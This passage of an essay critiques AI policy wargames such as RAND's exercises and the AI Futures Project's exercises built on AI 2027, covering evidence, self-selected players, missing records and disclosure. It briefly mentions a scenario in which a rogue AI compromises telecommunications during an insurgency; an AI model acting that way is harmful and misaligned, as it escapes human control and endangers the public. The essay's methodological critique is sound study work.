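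RAND is open about several limits. Smith and colleagues call AGI hypothetical, describe their results as an initial view, and say that their list of capabilities isn't exhaustive. They put off judging which policies are best until they have run a single scenario enough times to identify trends. The 2026 summaries go further and make recommendations to policymakers. They draw on more games, but more games can't show that a policy would work or that its benefits would exceed its costs. Some of the recommendations take this into account by suggesting tests, such as pilot programmes for shorter working weeks and universal basic income.

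### The loop between AI 2027 and its exercises

Sources give different numbers for the exercises behind the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* mentions about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people. On its About Us page, the project says that more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people informed the scenario, and that it has run over 30 in all. These statements are compatible, since the total may include sessions held after publication. About 25 is the better figure to cite for the exercises that informed the scenario.

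The exercises were one input to the scenario, along with trend extrapolation, expert feedback and experience of working at OpenAI. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They say that the research and the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when they discuss AI, and gave them a better sense of the strategic landscape. This is believable, because someone who has to decide what the president does on a particular day will notice gaps that are easy to miss when writing a general essay.

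The exercise now opens with the scenario's superhuman coder and stolen weights, and some later results follow closely from that opening. For instance, the AI Futures Project reports that there are "always" cyberattacks in its exercises, but players begin just after one side has stolen the other's most valuable software. This opening is also only one possibility. When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

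Bayes' rule shows when agreement between an exercise and a scenario counts as evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the scenario is right ÷ chance of the result if it is wrong)

Suppose a reader gives even odds that superintelligence would soon follow a superhuman coder, as it does in the scenario. Suppose also that 80 percent of exercises end in superintelligence. If the facilitator applies the same assumptions about technical progress whether or not they are true, the chance of that ending is 80 percent in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the reader's odds should stay even, however many exercises are run.

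Players' choices can provide some evidence, because players bring knowledge that the organisers did not write into the opening scenario. Suppose, using invented figures, that players would keep the government on the sidelines in 60 percent of exercises if real governments tend to leave the leading company in charge, and in 40 percent if they don't. One exercise with that result would raise the probability that real governments tend to do this from 50 to 60 percent. The calculation works only if the players resemble real officials and the facilitator hasn't pushed them towards that choice.

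Players' agreement with a scenario is weakest as evidence when they have read it, accept its premises and hear its authors rule on their moves. It is stronger evidence if they played before that part of the scenario was written, or if someone else supplied the opening and the rulings. Adaptations such as the AGI × Animals Wargame do not count as separate confirmation of the premises they share with the original scenario, no matter how different their players are.

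The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for high-quality alternative scenarios, which gives it a way out of the loop. It could start its exercise from the opening of one of these scenarios, perhaps one with slower progress or no stolen weights, and see which results recur. If governments in the exercise still hand power to the leading company, that finding no longer depends on the opening of *AI 2027*. The group also made its predictions concrete so that people could later judge who was right, and comparing its technical forecasts with real events will test them far better than further exercises could.

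### Recurring faults

The same few faults appear in all of these cases. They differ in how much an organiser can do about them after the game:

| Fault | Example | What the organiser can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that produce the result | Harms that arrive at fixed steps on a technology tree | Change the rule and run more games |
| Self-selected players | Sessions at effective altruism conferences | Describe the players and limit the claim to people like them |
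| Facilitators' views returning as findings | Designers who expect a race, judge the moves and then recall races | Have an outsider analyse the records |
| Missing records | The 26 Intelligence Rising games without a completed form | Say that the details are uncertain |
| Counts without denominators | "Sometimes" Taiwan faces an invasion in the AI Futures exercise | Count the cases, if the records allow it |

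Large totals can hide how few times each scenario was run. Girven reports 52 runs of RAND's games and more than 1,400 player hours. The games last two hours, so each run had about 13 players on average, but the runs were split among nine scenarios, with fewer than six runs of each on average.

The faults also reinforce one another. A facilitator who expects a race is more likely to remember one, and without records nobody can check that memory. Players who share the facilitator's expectations are less likely to question the ruling that started the race.

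### What a teaching game can discover

Organisers have a good answer to many of these criticisms. Nobody can observe the arrival of AGI in advance, so the alternative to an imperfect game is often a discussion among experts in which nobody plays the opponent. Many useful discoveries also don't depend on how often something happens. If a game reveals that a plan relies on a phone line the enemy controls, the planners need to fix the plan even if only one player noticed.

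Something very similar happened in the robot insurgency games. All four groups recommended responses that would require governments, companies and other countries to coordinate on a large scale. Players in only one group pointed out that the rogue AI had probably compromised the telecommunications needed for this. The other three groups missed the problem, but that doesn't weaken the point. They included experienced officials and analysts, so their silence suggests that the problem is easy to overlook.

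Repeating a game helps with discoveries like this one, even without experimental control. If a quarter of groups would notice a problem, the chance that at least one of four groups notices it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 percent, and with ten groups it is about 94 percent. This supports RAND's decision to keep its games short and invite players from many backgrounds, since different people are likely to notice different problems.

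Games can reveal missing plans in the same way. Players in two of the robot insurgency games wanted a strategy for communicating with the public but disagreed about what people should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The games couldn't show who was right, but they showed that a government without an agreed message could lose time on this argument during a real emergency, as the officials in the European exercises lost time debating what they were facing.

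Self-selection may even strengthen some results. If players who worry about AI safety still release a dangerous system without waiting, less worried people might well do the same. This is the best reason to take the Intelligence Rising result seriously. But players may care less about safety during a game, where losing harms nobody, than they do outside it.

The result can still lead to useful questions for real laboratories: who has the authority to delay a release, what evidence would make them do it, and whether they ever have. The answers would be evidence about companies, and the game would deserve credit for the questions.

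### What to disclose, and what to claim

Readers need to know more than the rules of the game. A published account should give them:

- the purpose of the game, who paid for it, and what the organisers expected to happen. Smith and colleagues name RAND's donors and say that they have no influence over the findings.
- the number of runs, including any that the organisers restarted or abandoned, and the number with complete records
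- how the organisers found the players, and the mix of backgrounds in each session
- the briefing, the role descriptions, the rules, the odds of any dice rolls and every change between runs. Smith and colleagues, for instance, disclose small changes that they made to the scenario to sharpen discussion.
- who decided the results of players' actions, and which important events that person suggested
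- for each pattern, the number of games in which it could have happened and the number in which it did
- what any AI tool did in the analysis, and how people checked its work
- which recommendations came from players, which came from the authors, and what other evidence supports them

Most of this can go in an appendix, but the main limits should be in the same sentence as the claim. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclosed their teaching purpose, missing forms and reliance on memory, but none of these disclosures reached Axios' readers. Journalists are more likely to repeat "in 12 of the 17 games with records" than to look for the number of records in the methods section.

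What an organiser can claim depends on the design of the game:

| Type of game | Claims it can support | Claims it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| A single teaching session | These players overlooked a problem that others can now check | Most groups would overlook it |
| A repeated teaching game, recalled by its facilitators | Hypotheses about what players tend to do under its rules | Precise rates, or what caused players' choices |
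| A repeated scenario with notes from every run | What people like these notice, want and disagree about | The policies they want would work |
| An exercise that starts from a published scenario | What players do once they accept its premises | The premises are true |
| A set of games in which the organiser changes one thing at random | Whether the change affects players' decisions | Real governments or companies would react in the same way |

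A small change to an existing game can sometimes let it support a stronger claim. Smith and colleagues say that players in future runs may be able to trace the cyberattack quickly. If RAND gave this ability to half the groups, chosen at random, it could find out whether faster attribution changes what players recommend, and by how much.
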